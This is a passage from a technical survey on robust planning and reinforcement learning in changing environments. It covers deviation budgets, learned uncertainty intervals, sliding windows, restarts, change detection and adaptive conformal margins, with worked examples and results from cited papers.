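$$v_t(s,d)=\max_a\min\Big\{r_0+\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[v_{t+1}(s',d)\big],\ \min_{(p,r)\in\mathcal{U}_s}\big(r+\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[v_{t+1}(s',d-1)\big]\big)\Big\}.$$

Nature can either follow the nominal model and save its budget or use one deviation now. When no deviations remain ($d=0$), it must follow the nominal model. The planner solves the problem backwards from the last step, as in ordinary dynamic programming, but with $D+1$ copies of every state, so the computing time grows roughly in proportion to $D$.

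This handles the case of ten dangerous steps that can come at any time. Because of discounting, nature does the most damage by using all ten deviations immediately, so the guarantee is about 62, the same as when the danger was certain to last for the first ten steps. But taking the safe option for ten steps and then returning no longer helps, because nature can save its deviations until the agent comes back.

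To choose $D$, Mannor and colleagues assume that deviations occur independently. If the expected number is $m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the actual number is no more than

$$m+\frac{1}{3}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18\,m}{\log(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

With a 5 per cent chance of a deviation on each of 100 days, $m=5$. For 95 per cent confidence the formula gives 11.6, so a budget of 11 deviations is enough. A static set would allow a deviation on all 100 days.

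One test of the method simulated a shop that orders stock every day for 100 days. On a normal day the number of customers follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10, but on occasional rush days 20 arrive at once. With a budget close to the expected number of rush days, the policy did about as well as the best policy computed from their true frequency. Policies that planned for no rushes or for a rush every day did worse.

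The agent must be able to tell when a deviation has happened. A helicopter pilot can see a storm, but a shopkeeper has to infer a deviation from the number of customers. In the simulated shop this works reasonably well, because a normal day brings 20 or more customers only about once in 290 days. Mannor and colleagues suggest counting every day with that many customers as a deviation and adding one or two to the budget. Smaller changes, such as a rise in average demand from 10 to 12, would be much harder to recognise from a single day.

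If nature must instead choose at the start which states deviate, and the agent never observes the deviations, the problem becomes NP-hard, even when each state's possible kernels lie on a line segment. The problem remains tractable if only the rewards are uncertain.

*Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (2016) generalizes the limit on the number of deviations. As Grand-Clément explains, nature's remaining options can depend on its earlier choices, as long as those choices lead to at most $k$ different sets of options. The planner adds a label for the current set to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most $k$. An ordinary set that is rectangular over states has $k=1$, and a limit of $D$ deviations has $k=D+1$.

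Some simple-looking sets need a very large $k$, which adds so many states that the method becomes impractical. Grand-Clément also stresses that the agent must observe the transition probabilities nature has used, not just the states that followed. It is unclear how to extend the general method to problems without a final step.

A budget of deviations suits brief disturbances such as storms and rushes better than changes of regime, because each step away from the nominal model uses up one deviation. If roadworks alter the traffic for 500 trips, the planner needs a budget of 500, even though the environment changed only once. A planner could count changes of regime instead, but the state would then have to include the current regime, which the agent would need to observe or infer.

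### Where the limit comes from

Neither kind of limit is much use without a sensible value for $L$ or $D$. Engineers can sometimes derive $L$ from physics, for example from how fast a vehicle loses mass as it burns fuel. Otherwise they have to estimate it from data or tune it.

*Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025), which concerns decisions based on drifting data rather than reinforcement learning, assumes that the planner knows how fast the distribution can drift. In practice, it suggests choosing the drift parameters that lead to the best decisions. The limit on drift need not grow in proportion to time. Over 100 periods, linear growth allows 100 times the movement of one period, while growth with the square root of time allows only ten times. Square-root growth is typical of an environment that wanders back and forth, and a set that grows linearly, as in RATS, would be too cautious there.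 But when the drift is random, such a limit may hold only with high probability, in which case the paper's guarantees don't apply directly.

*Lipschitz Lifelong Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mastering Non-Stationary Tasks* (2025) comes closer to measuring $L$. It uses transitions collected during planning to estimate the distance between two MDPs, combining the difference in rewards with a weighted difference in transition probabilities. Given enough samples, the estimate is accurate with high probability. A planner could use the largest distance between successive environments as its $L$, but if all the samples came from a stable period, that figure would not help predict the size of the next jump.

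The limit can also vary over time. *TCRL* (2026) ties the permitted change at each step to the size of the previous disturbance, so the adversary can gradually build up to stronger attacks. The adversary disturbs the agent's observations, though, not the transition kernel.

Other recent work treats jumps separately from drift. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) distinguishes the total amount of drift, changes in its speed and abrupt switches, instead of using one constant for all three. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) lets the kernel change arbitrarily at a fixed set of steps in each episode, while the other steps follow an unknown kernel that stays the same. This model would suit a delivery route with one unpredictable ferry crossing, where the driver can learn the rest from experience, but it fits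 less well when a jump can come at any point.

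## Learning the set from recent data

Speed limits and deviation budgets depend on a number that the planner has to supply in advance. If the agent keeps observing its environment, the planner can instead rebuild the uncertainty set as new observations arrive. The planner then has to set how long old observations should count.

### Intervals from counts

Suppose the agent has taken an action $N$ times in the same state and counted how often each next state followed. The simplest uncertainty set gives each transition probability an interval around its observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true mean, gives the half-width

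$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2N}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted probability of error. At 95 per cent confidence, the half-width is 0.136 after 100 samples and 0.043 after 1,000. If the confidence level has to hold for 100 probabilities at once, the second figure rises to 0.064. Like Iyengar's radius, the half-width shrinks as data accumulate, which cures over-conservatism in a constant environment.

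Now suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.9 for 1,000 samples, and the probability then jumps to 0.5. After $m$ more samples, the pooled frequency is on average

$$0.5+\frac{400}{1000+m},$$

while the half-width is about $1.36/\sqrt{1000+m}$. The interval contains the true probability again, in expectation, only after about 86,000 new samples. This recovery time grows with the square of the amount of old data. With 10,000 old samples, it would be about 8.7 million. The longer the stable period, the worse the under-protection after it ends.

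Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, point out that established methods for learning such intervals assume a single fixed MDP. They consider a drone that can take a short route in light wind but needs a detour in strong wind. Their method learns intervals for many sampled weather conditions, then bounds the risk that one policy will perform worse than its guaranteed level in new conditions from the same distribution. The method still uses one policy for all weather, so the drone may take the detour on a calm day.

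### Keeping only the latest samples

The simplest remedy is a sliding window. If the planner keeps only the last 200 samples, the interval contains the new probability, in expectation, about 150 samples after a change, and all the old data are gone after 200. But the interval's half-width stays at 0.096, no matter how long the environment remains the same.

A policy can react to a change before its interval contains the true probability, so coverage isn't the only thing that matters. In the earlier example with two risky routes and a safe one, a robust driver takes a risky route only if the lower end of that route's interval is at least 0.8. Suppose the good and bad routes swap permanently after 1,000 steps, and the driver watches both on the traffic cameras. The table shows what happens if the observed frequencies match the true probabilities, and how often random variation makes the driver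 take the safe route needlessly in a stable period.

| Data in use | Steps before leaving the bad route | Steps before taking the new good route | Needless caution in stable periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 397 | about 2,200 | almost never |
| Last 200 | 27 | about 173 | 0.1% of steps |
| Last 100 | 4 | 97 | 23% of steps |

Both windows do much better than the pooled data after the swap. The shorter one loses about 18 per cent of the return in stable periods, because its interval is so wide that a few unlucky trips push the lower end below 0.8. Neither window solves the original version of the example, in which the model was out of date for only ten steps in every hundred. The longer window wouldn't react at all in that time.

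### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, propose a more gradual way to forget. Each transition probability starts with a prior interval, which in their experiments runs from 0.0001 to 0.9999, and a strength $n$, the number of samples that the prior counts for. If the agent takes the action $N$ times and sees a particular next state $k$ times, each bound $b$ of that state's interval becomes

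$$b'=\frac{n\,b+k}{n+N}.$$

Each new bound is a weighted average of the old bound and the new frequency. The old bound's weight depends on a strength, which is itself an interval, initially from 5 to 10. The update uses the higher strength if the new data agree with the current intervals and the lower one if they conflict, so conflicting data have more influence. The rule checks the lower and upper bounds separately. The data conflict with the lower bounds if some next state appeared less often than its lower bound allows. After each update, both strengths grow by $N$.

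As the strengths grow, the intervals soon respond to new data as slowly as the pooled estimate does. After 1,000 samples at 0.9, the strengths are 1,005 and 1,010, and another 1,000 samples at 0.5 would move the interval only to about 0.70. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap both strengths for environments that may change.

Because the lower and upper bounds are checked separately, an interval can widen again. Suppose the walking robot's long stride has the intervals 0.65 to 0.75 for steady, 0.15 to 0.25 for stumbling and 0.10 to 0.20 for fallen, with strengths capped at 50 and 500. In 100 new strides, the robot ends up steady 56 times, stumbling 24 times and fallen 20 times. The frequency of "steady" is below its lower bound, so the lower bounds use the strength of 50, and the one for "steady" falls from 0.65 to 0.59. No frequency exceeds its upper bound, so the upper bounds use the strength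 of 500, and the one for "steady" falls only from 0.75 to 0.72. The interval for "steady" therefore widens from 0.10 to about 0.13.

Under the published formulas, this can't happen if an action has only two outcomes and learning starts from the prior that Suilen and colleagues use. A success rate below its lower bound implies a failure rate above its upper bound, so the update uses the lower strength for every bound. The interval then both moves and shrinks. For example, 50 successes in 100 trials would move an interval of 0.88 to 0.92 to roughly 0.63 to 0.64. Each further batch with the same result would move both bounds two thirds of the remaining distance to 0.5. In expectation, the interval approaches the new probability but never contains it.

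Suilen and colleagues tested the capped version on a chain of 30 states, where the aim is to reach the end in as few steps as possible. One action moves the agent forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends it back to the start. A second action has the opposite odds, and a third has even odds. The best policy takes about 69 steps on average, whereas always choosing the even-odds action would take about a billion. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 runs through the chain, they swapped the probabilities so that the second action became the best. They compared their intervals with point estimates and with UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm, and capped the memory of those methods similarly. Over 100 repetitions, only the linearly updating intervals led to an optimal policy both before and after the change, and these intervals adapted faster with lower caps. Suilen and colleagues left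 Hoeffding intervals out of this test because a change in the distribution makes their guarantee meaningless.

The experiment shows that the method can find the right action again, which is easier than restoring coverage. Every action in the chain has two outcomes, so the intervals adapted by moving, and this was enough to identify the better action. The agent also relied on a separate exploration policy, which took some actions at random to collect samples. The reported performance excludes that policy's losses. Suilen and colleagues found the random actions necessary, especially in the chain.

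### Moving the centre, keeping the radius

In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019) update only the centre of the set. The centre is the posterior mean, the average kernel given a prior and everything the agent has observed. They keep the radius fixed because optimising it again with every new observation would make the problem hard to solve. Like the pooled frequency, the posterior mean includes all earlier episodes, so it changes slowly after a long stable period.

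The agent also explores by adding random noise to its robust value estimates, with more noise for actions it has tried less often. In a small test problem, a safe action earned 0.14, while risky actions earned 1 with a probability that changed from 0.001 to 0.8, then to 0.1 and finally to 0.9, so the best choice switched with every change. A robust agent whose fixed uncertainty set covered all these probabilities always chose the safe action. Derman and colleagues' agent adapted to the changes and earned more than a non-robust agent that explored in a similar way.

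For larger problems, Derman and colleagues hold the whole set fixed and keep only the exploration noise. In one experiment, the agents learned to balance a pole whose length changed from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. The exploring agent learned more slowly at first but recovered much faster, and the standard robust agent never regained its best return. Both agents used fixed sets, so the faster recovery is evidence that exploration helps, but not that a learned set works better than a fixed one.

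### Discarding models that no longer fit

Sometimes the planner already has several complete models and only needs to find out which is right. *Online MDP with Transition Prototypes* (Sun, Qi and Shen, 2024) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where a local hospital, a national institute and an international meta-analysis might each supply a model. The uncertainty set starts with all these models, called prototypes. Before each episode, the planner compares their predictions with the observed frequencies, using the most frequently sampled state and action at each stage of the task. It removes any prototype whose error is too large to be sampling noise, then computes a robust policy for the rest. The policy becomes less cautious as the set shrinks.

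The method assumes that one of the prototypes is true and stays true, and it never restores a prototype it has removed. If the planner had removed a prototype with success probability 0.5 in favour of one with 0.9, and the environment then switched to 0.5, the set would permanently exclude the true kernel. As new data pulled the pooled frequency away from 0.9, the rule would eventually remove the remaining prototype and leave the set empty.

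When the assumption holds, the early caution is worthwhile. In the conference version, *Online MDP with Prototypes Information*, Sun and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 20 cells. It collected more reward in the first episodes than UCBVI, a standard algorithm that starts without prototypes. When the method had ten randomly generated prototypes, UCBVI was slightly ahead after 2,000 episodes. Adding prototypes makes the set more likely to contain the true environment, but the method then takes longer to tell them apart.

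### A budget for the total amount of change

Theoretical work on learning in changing environments often limits the total amount of change, however it is spread over time. The variation budget of the kernel over $T$ steps is

$$B_p=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big\lVert p_{t+1}(\cdot\mid s,a)-p_t(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1 .$$

A jump in the success probability from 0.9 to 0.5 uses 0.8 units of this budget, because the probabilities of success and failure each change by 0.4. A steady drift from 0.9 to 0.5 uses the same amount. The rewards have a similar budget, $B_r$.

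Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use a version of dynamic regret based on long-run average rewards:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\rho_t^{*}-\mathbb{E}[r_t]\big).$$

Here $\rho_t^{*}$ is the best long-run average reward that any policy could achieve if the environment stayed as it is at step $t$. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) applies the same two ideas to continuous control. It compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode.

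Cheung and colleagues' algorithm estimates the kernel from a sliding window of $W$ steps. Around each estimate, it builds a confidence set with the usual radius for sampling error plus an extra margin $\eta$. With $S$ states and an average of $A$ actions per state, they choose

$$W=\frac{3\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}T^{1/2}}{(B_r+B_p+1)^{1/2}},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{(B_p+1)\,W}{T}}.$$

Suppose a problem has two states, two actions in each, constant rewards and a million steps. If the kernel makes one jump of 0.8, the window is about 5,000 steps long and the margin is 0.10. With 100 such jumps, the window shrinks to about 750 steps and the margin grows to 0.25, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. The ordinary radius is much larger, at about 1.25 with 95 per cent confidence, if the agent divides those 750 steps equally among the four state-action pairs.

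The extra margin, which Cheung and colleagues call confidence widening, corrects an error that a window alone can introduce. In their example, each of two states has one action that stays and one that crosses to the other state, and the environment sometimes swaps the two actions. An agent that happens to choose the staying action almost every time will see hardly any crossings. With a window of 400 steps and three swaps, it can estimate from its data that crossing takes 101 steps on average, although the right action always crosses in one. The wider set includes kernels in which crossing is easy, so the agent keeps trying to reach the other state.

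### Optimistic and pessimistic use of the same interval

Cheung and colleagues' agent picks the kernel in the set that gives the highest reward and acts as if it were true, whereas a robust planner picks the one that gives the lowest. Widening the set therefore leads the optimistic agent to explore more but makes the robust planner more cautious.

Suppose one route succeeds with probability 0.6, known almost exactly, and another has an interval from 0.4 to 0.8. The optimistic driver takes the uncertain route and soon learns how good it is. The robust driver takes the known route and, if there are no traffic cameras, collects no more data about the other one. A sliding window eventually drops the old data about that route, its interval grows to the full range from 0 to 1, and the robust driver has even less reason to try it. If the route's success probability later rises to 0.9, the robust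 driver will not discover the improvement.

This problem exists even when the data isn't noisy. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) studies a simpler problem without states, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards change. When noise is low, the agent needs fewer samples to estimate each option's average reward, but it must still keep checking options that may have improved while it wasn't using them.

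Suilen and colleagues combine the two uses by exploring with a mostly optimistic policy and computing the robust policy from the same intervals. This is convenient when a simulator or a test vehicle can collect the data. But a single robot at work would have to take the risks of exploration itself, which may defeat the purpose of a robust policy.

### Restarting

A planner can also discard all its data from time to time. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) restarts an optimistic learner after phases of length $i^2/V^2$ for $i=1,2,3,\dots$, where $V$ is the combined variation of rewards and kernel. In a run of a million steps, the last phase would be about 24,000 steps for $V=0.8$ and about 1,100 for $V=80$. Within each phase, the learner adds the variation to the confidence radius.

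Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem, Ortner and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $V$ is the total variation and $T$ is the length of the run. If the total variation stays the same, the bound is about four times as large for a run eight times as long. Cheung and colleagues' bound grows faster, as $T^{3/4}$, but their algorithm needs only the total budgets, while Ortner and colleagues' algorithm needs the variation within every phase.

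These results are about very long runs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regret can't exceed the number of steps. For two states, two actions in each and a single jump of 0.8, the constants in Ortner and colleagues' bound are so large that the bound falls below this trivial limit only after about ten billion steps.

The earlier RestartQ-UCB algorithm restarts on a fixed schedule and resets every action value to the highest possible return each time, so the agent has to learn everything again. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) try to keep more of what the agent has learned by raising each value only by the most it could have changed under the variation budget. In a task with five steps and rewards of up to 1, a first-step action value of 1.2 that may have risen by 0.3 would reset to 1.5 instead of 5. They also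 restart when the agent's reward falls, rather than on a schedule.

Together, these two changes reduced dynamic regret by 74 per cent in randomly generated problems and by 45 per cent in a hard exploration task that changed abruptly every 1,001 episodes. Another version, which resets only selected values and uses a different base algorithm, reduced regret by 91 per cent in the exploration task, but its advantage began to shrink after several thousand episodes. The tests were small, with five steps per episode and five runs per test. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are partly heuristic and that users rarely know the variation budget in practice.

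An agent can partly make up for not knowing the budget by experimenting with its settings. Cheung and colleagues' second algorithm divides the run into blocks, tries different windows and margins, and favours those that produced the most reward. Its bound has the same order as the one for a known budget. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) applies a similar approach to the learning rates and restarts of a policy-gradient method, and also proves a bound on dynamic regret. This approach doesn't always remove the disadvantage of not knowing the budget. Zhang proves that in noise-free problems with $A$ options, a single policy that has to match the best rate for every possible budget has a loss that grows at least as fast as $(T/A)^{1/4}$.

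### Bounds for a worst-case objective

All these regret bounds concern the ordinary return under the kernels that occur. None covers a robust objective, in which the agent must do well under the worst kernel in a set, while the environment changes. Sun and colleagues' bound doesn't either, since it concerns the ordinary return under one constant kernel. Sun and colleagues mention an earlier method by Dong and colleagues (2022), who measure regret by the worst-case return, but for an uncertainty set of fixed size.

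Part of Ortner and colleagues' proof would still help a robust planner, because it shows that adding a phase's variation to the radius makes the set contain, with high probability, every kernel that occurs during that phase. This is true whether the planner uses the set optimistically or pessimistically, so a robust policy's worst-case guarantee would still hold after a jump. However, the planner has to know each phase's variation in advance. If it expects one jump of 0.8 but doesn't know when, it has to add 0.8 to the radius in every phase, so the radius can never fall below 0.8, however much data it collects in a stable period.

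## Widening the set when predictions fail

A planner can keep the margin small and widen it once the model's predictions start to fail, rather than allow for a jump in every period. In some methods, an alarm triggers worst-case planning, which lasts until the agent has relearned the dynamics. Others have no alarm and adjust the margin a little after every prediction.

### Worst-case planning while the agent relearns

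*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticizes two features of RATS, the tree search that plans against a growing uncertainty set. RATS needs an exact model of the current environment, which an agent rarely has just after a change. It also stays equally cautious everywhere, even where the agent has learned the environment well.

Their own method, ADA-MCTS, builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action by simulating many possible futures. The agent keeps a model from before the change and trains a new one on the data it has collected since. Whenever the search simulates an action, it has to choose a next state:

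1. The new model is a Bayesian neural network, which produces many slightly different predictions. Their spread shows how little the model knows about that state and action, and the noise they predict shows how random the environment is.
2. The search compares both quantities with those of the old model. If neither exceeds the old value by more than a small threshold, it draws the next state from the new model.
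3. Otherwise, it assumes that the action leads to the worst next state that the old model considers reachable.

In effect, ADA-MCTS changes the uncertainty set separately for each state and action. The set contains either one kernel or every distribution over the reachable next states.

The agent doesn't need to know what has changed, but Luo and colleagues assume that it knows when a change has occurred. They suggest that an anomaly detector could signal the change. Their experiments don't include a detector, so the results don't account for detection delays or false alarms.

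The tests used three small grids on which the agent sometimes slips. Before the change, it moved in the intended direction with probability 0.7. The table shows the average discounted reward for some of the new probabilities.

| Grid and new probability | ADA-MCTS | RATS, true new dynamics | RATS, old model | Ordinary search, old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking, 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 | −0.52 |
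| Cliff walking, 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Cliff walking, 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Frozen lake, 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | −0.89 |
| Frozen lake, 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Frozen lake, 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Bridge, 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Bridge, 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 |

ADA-MCTS beat RATS in 16 of the 18 settings, even though RATS had the true new dynamics. Both exceptions were on ground that had stopped being slippery, though Luo and colleagues mention only one of them. Part of the lead may come from the search, because RATS searched only three moves ahead to avoid deeper trees that took hours per decision.

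In the rows with probability 1.0, pessimism reduced ADA-MCTS's reward. Compared with an ordinary planner that kept using the old model after the change, ADA-MCTS earned 27 per cent less on the cliff, 21 per cent less on the lake and 75 per cent less on the bridge. The agent can tell from an alarm that the environment has changed but not whether it has become more dangerous, so the agent turns cautious even when conditions improve.

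### The trade between delay and false alarms

Any detector that reacts faster also raises more false alarms. In the example with two risky routes and a safe one, a driver who reacts to the first clear sign of a swap detects it after about 2.3 steps on average, but has 2.5 false alarms in 90 stable steps. If the driver waits for two clear signs in a row, false alarms drop to about one in 1,400 stable steps, but the average delay rises to about eight steps. That delay is harmless if the swap lasts 500 steps, but makes detection nearly useless if it lasts only ten.

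Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, study this trade in a simpler problem, where a learner tracks an average that sometimes jumps. Their detector splits the data since the last restart at every possible point and computes

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n\,m}{n+m}}\;\big|\bar X_{\text{before}}-\bar X_{\text{after}}\big|,$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of observations before and after the split and $\sigma$ measures the noise. It raises an alarm when the largest of these values passes a threshold. The threshold rises slowly with time, which keeps the expected number of false alarms below a chosen budget however long the run lasts.

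Such reliability makes the detector slow. Suppose it watches one route, with a budget of 0.1 false alarms, and the success rate falls from 0.95 to 0.55 after 1,000 trips. If the observed averages match the true rates, the alarm comes about 85 trips later. Even a better detector would have some delay. Gafni and colleagues prove that any method with few false alarms needs a number of observations proportional to $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ times the logarithm of the length of the run, where $\Delta$ is the size of the jump. A jump half as large therefore takes about four times as long to detect.

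A missed change also makes the next one harder to detect. Suppose the success rate is 0.95 for 100 trips, 0.55 for the next 100 and then 0.95 again. A detector that missed the drop compares the latest trips with a pooled average of 0.75. The increase then looks like 0.2 instead of 0.4, so detecting it takes roughly four times as much data. Gafni and colleagues prove that their threshold limits this problem, because only small or brief changes can go undetected for long. They conclude that a detector shouldn't try to catch every change.

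### Probing, testing and restarting

ADA-MCTS relies on an outside signal to tell it that the environment has changed. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) is a wrapper that adds change detection to any learning algorithm designed for a constant environment. The algorithm learns as usual in most episodes, but at regular intervals DARLING inserts a probing episode in which the agent acts at random, and uses the results only to look for changes. Probing is necessary because a good learner rarely repeats actions it considers bad, so it could miss a change in their effects.

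For every state, action and step of the episode, DARLING records the rewards and next states it observes while probing. It then tests each record for a shift in its average. If any test raises an alarm, DARLING clears all the records and restarts the learner.

DARLING has no uncertainty set or safety margin, and the restarted learner isn't pessimistic. A robust planner could use the alarm but would have to add its own caution while the learner starts again.

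Its guarantee concerns ordinary dynamic regret. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode, $N$ changes and $T$ episodes, the regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{S A H^{3} N T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. If the number of changes stays the same, the bound is 2.8 times as large for a run eight times as long, compared with four times for earlier methods whose bounds grow as $T^{2/3}$.

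The proof requires enough time between changes for the tests to collect their samples. It also assumes that random actions reach every state, at every step of the episode, with some minimum probability. If the agent can reach a state only through a long sequence of correct moves, that probability is tiny and the required time between changes is very long.

DARLING's main predecessor was MASTER, which Wei and Luo published in 2021. MASTER raises an alarm when the learner's results violate the regret guarantee that would hold in a constant environment. Gerogiannis and colleagues found that this test is so conservative that it can't raise an alarm before about $1.4\times10^{19}$ episodes, which would take almost 400 million years at DARLING's speed of 0.83 milliseconds per episode. They also found an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound. MASTER schedules several copies of the learner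 at random, and a key lemma conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of this schedule but then uses the old probabilities. They know of no way to repair the proof, which leaves MASTER without a valid regret bound. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) had already argued that the bound was trivial.

In tests of 50,000 episodes on ten environments, DARLING collected more reward than every competitor whenever the changes were sudden, even though nearly all these tests didn't meet the conditions of the proof. Detection may not explain the whole lead. With $S\times A\times H=1{,}000$, the probing rate in the theorem starts at about one episode in 1,700. In the hardest tests, the environment changed every 76 episodes on average, so DARLING can't have detected most of the changes. Some of its advantage there probably comes from the newer learning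 algorithm inside it. The listed competitors don't include that algorithm on its own.

### A margin that moves after every prediction

A planner can do without an alarm if the margin itself responds to errors. Let $q_t$ be the margin at step $t$. A miss occurs when the model's error is larger than the margin. The rule is

$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\,(\text{miss}_t-\alpha),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target share of misses and $\eta$ is the step size. The margin therefore rises by $\eta(1-\alpha)$ after a miss and falls by $\eta\alpha$ after any other step.

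The idea comes from Gibbs and Candès, whose *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) adjusts the confidence level of a prediction set after each outcome. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) applies the update directly to the margin and shows that the original method is a special case. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes the 2021 method as a feedback controller.

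The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After $T$ steps,

$$\frac{\text{number of misses}}{T}-\alpha=\frac{q_{T+1}-q_1}{\eta T}.$$

If the errors never exceed $B$, the margin can't rise far above $B$, because once it passes $B$ it covers every error and can only fall. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as $T$ grows. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the share of misses stays within $(B+\eta)/(\eta T)$ of its target for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary. With $B=0.4$ and $\eta=0.05$, the bound is 9 percentage points after 100 steps and 0.9 after 1,000.

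The step size has to stay constant. *Adaptive Conformal Filtering for Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2026), which also uses 0.05, explains that a shrinking step would turn the margin into a fixed quantile that could no longer follow lasting shifts.

The guarantee applies only to the average over time, so the rule's misses may cluster in the steps just after a change. The same is true of a fixed radius with the same overall coverage.

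### The moving margin on the two routes

Suppose the driver uses $q$ as the total variation radius, with $\eta=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.1$, and $q$ starts at 0.05. The model is outdated for the first ten steps and right again for the next 90. The driver can observe the model's error, which is 0.4 during the swap and 0 afterwards.

After three misses the margin is 0.185, which is above 0.15, so the driver changes to the safe route. The margin keeps rising until it covers the whole error, and it is 0.40 when the swap ends. It then takes 51 stable steps to fall below 0.15 again. The delay loses 3 points and the needless caution loses 30.6, so the total return is about 40, far below the 64 from a small fixed radius.

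The rule misses 8 times in 100 steps, so its coverage is 92 per cent, which exceeds the 90 per cent target. The margin returns to normal slowly because of that target. With $\alpha=0.1$, one miss raises the margin by as much as nine covered steps together lower it.

The next table shows some variations, all with a margin that can't fall below zero.

| Rule | Steps before the safe route | Needlessly cautious steps | Total return |
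|---|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.05 | 3 | 51 | 40.4 |
| Step size 0.2 | 1 | 16 | 63.4 |
| Step size 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 67.6 |
| Step size 0.05, margin capped at 0.2 | 3 | 11 | 64.4 |
| Step size 0.05, reset when the model is right again | 3 | 0 | 71.0 |
| Small fixed radius | never | 0 | 64.0 |

A larger step size helps in this example because the driver never misjudges a miss. In practice, the driver sees successes and failures, not the kernel, and will sometimes record a miss when the model is right. When the margin is zero and the step size is 0.5, one false miss causes seven cautious steps and loses 4.2 points, enough to erase the lead over the fixed radius. The same false miss has no effect when the step size is 0.05. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes new work that limits the effect of such false signals on the long-run miss rate and corrects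 the update.

Resetting the margin works best, provided the driver knows when the model is accurate again. Resetting it during the swap would send the driver down the bad route for another three steps. ADA-MCTS makes this decision by relaxing its caution wherever confidence in the new model is high enough.

The rule also ignores the size of the error. In the example, the first error exceeds the margin by 0.35, yet the margin rises by only 0.045, the same amount as if the error had barely exceeded it. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) adds a term that depends on how far the error lies from the margin. The step size is also hard to choose, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) warns that choosing it becomes much harder with many streams of data. A planner with a separate margin for every state and action would have this problem.

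The cap in the table resembles one in *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses adaptive conformal inference to resize an uncertainty set around a robot's predictions. The radius adjusts to recent errors but can't exceed a maximum calibrated on whole runs. When data is scarce, the method uses this maximum, so the robot starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as it collects data. A cap shortens the return to normal, but it can keep the true kernel outside the set. In the two-route example, a radius of 0.2 doesn't cover the error of 0.4 but is large enough to make the driver take the safe route.

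### Filtering actions with a safety margin

Some methods leave the policy's objective unchanged and put the margin in a filter that blocks risky actions. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use such a filter, called a shield, for simulated robots whose mass, friction, damping, inertia and gravity vary from one episode to the next. The robot doesn't observe these parameters. A model infers the current dynamics from recent transitions and predicts the next state for several candidate actions. Each action then receives the score

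$$\nu(\text{predicted next state})-2L\,\Gamma_t,$$

where $\nu$ measures safety, for example as the distance to the nearest obstacle, $L$ is the fastest rate at which $\nu$ can change and $\Gamma_t$ is an adaptive conformal margin. The shield chooses among the actions with the highest positive scores. If there are none, it takes the one with the best score.

The robots had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles without touching hazards. The parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, while the tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 and added obstacles. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training penalty for actions that lead to later violations, and this kept violations low without losing much reward. Some of the six competing algorithms were as safe but got less reward, although all six received the true parameters. The robots checked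 their actions on 7 to 29 per cent of steps, and the running time per episode rose by 5 to 45 per cent.

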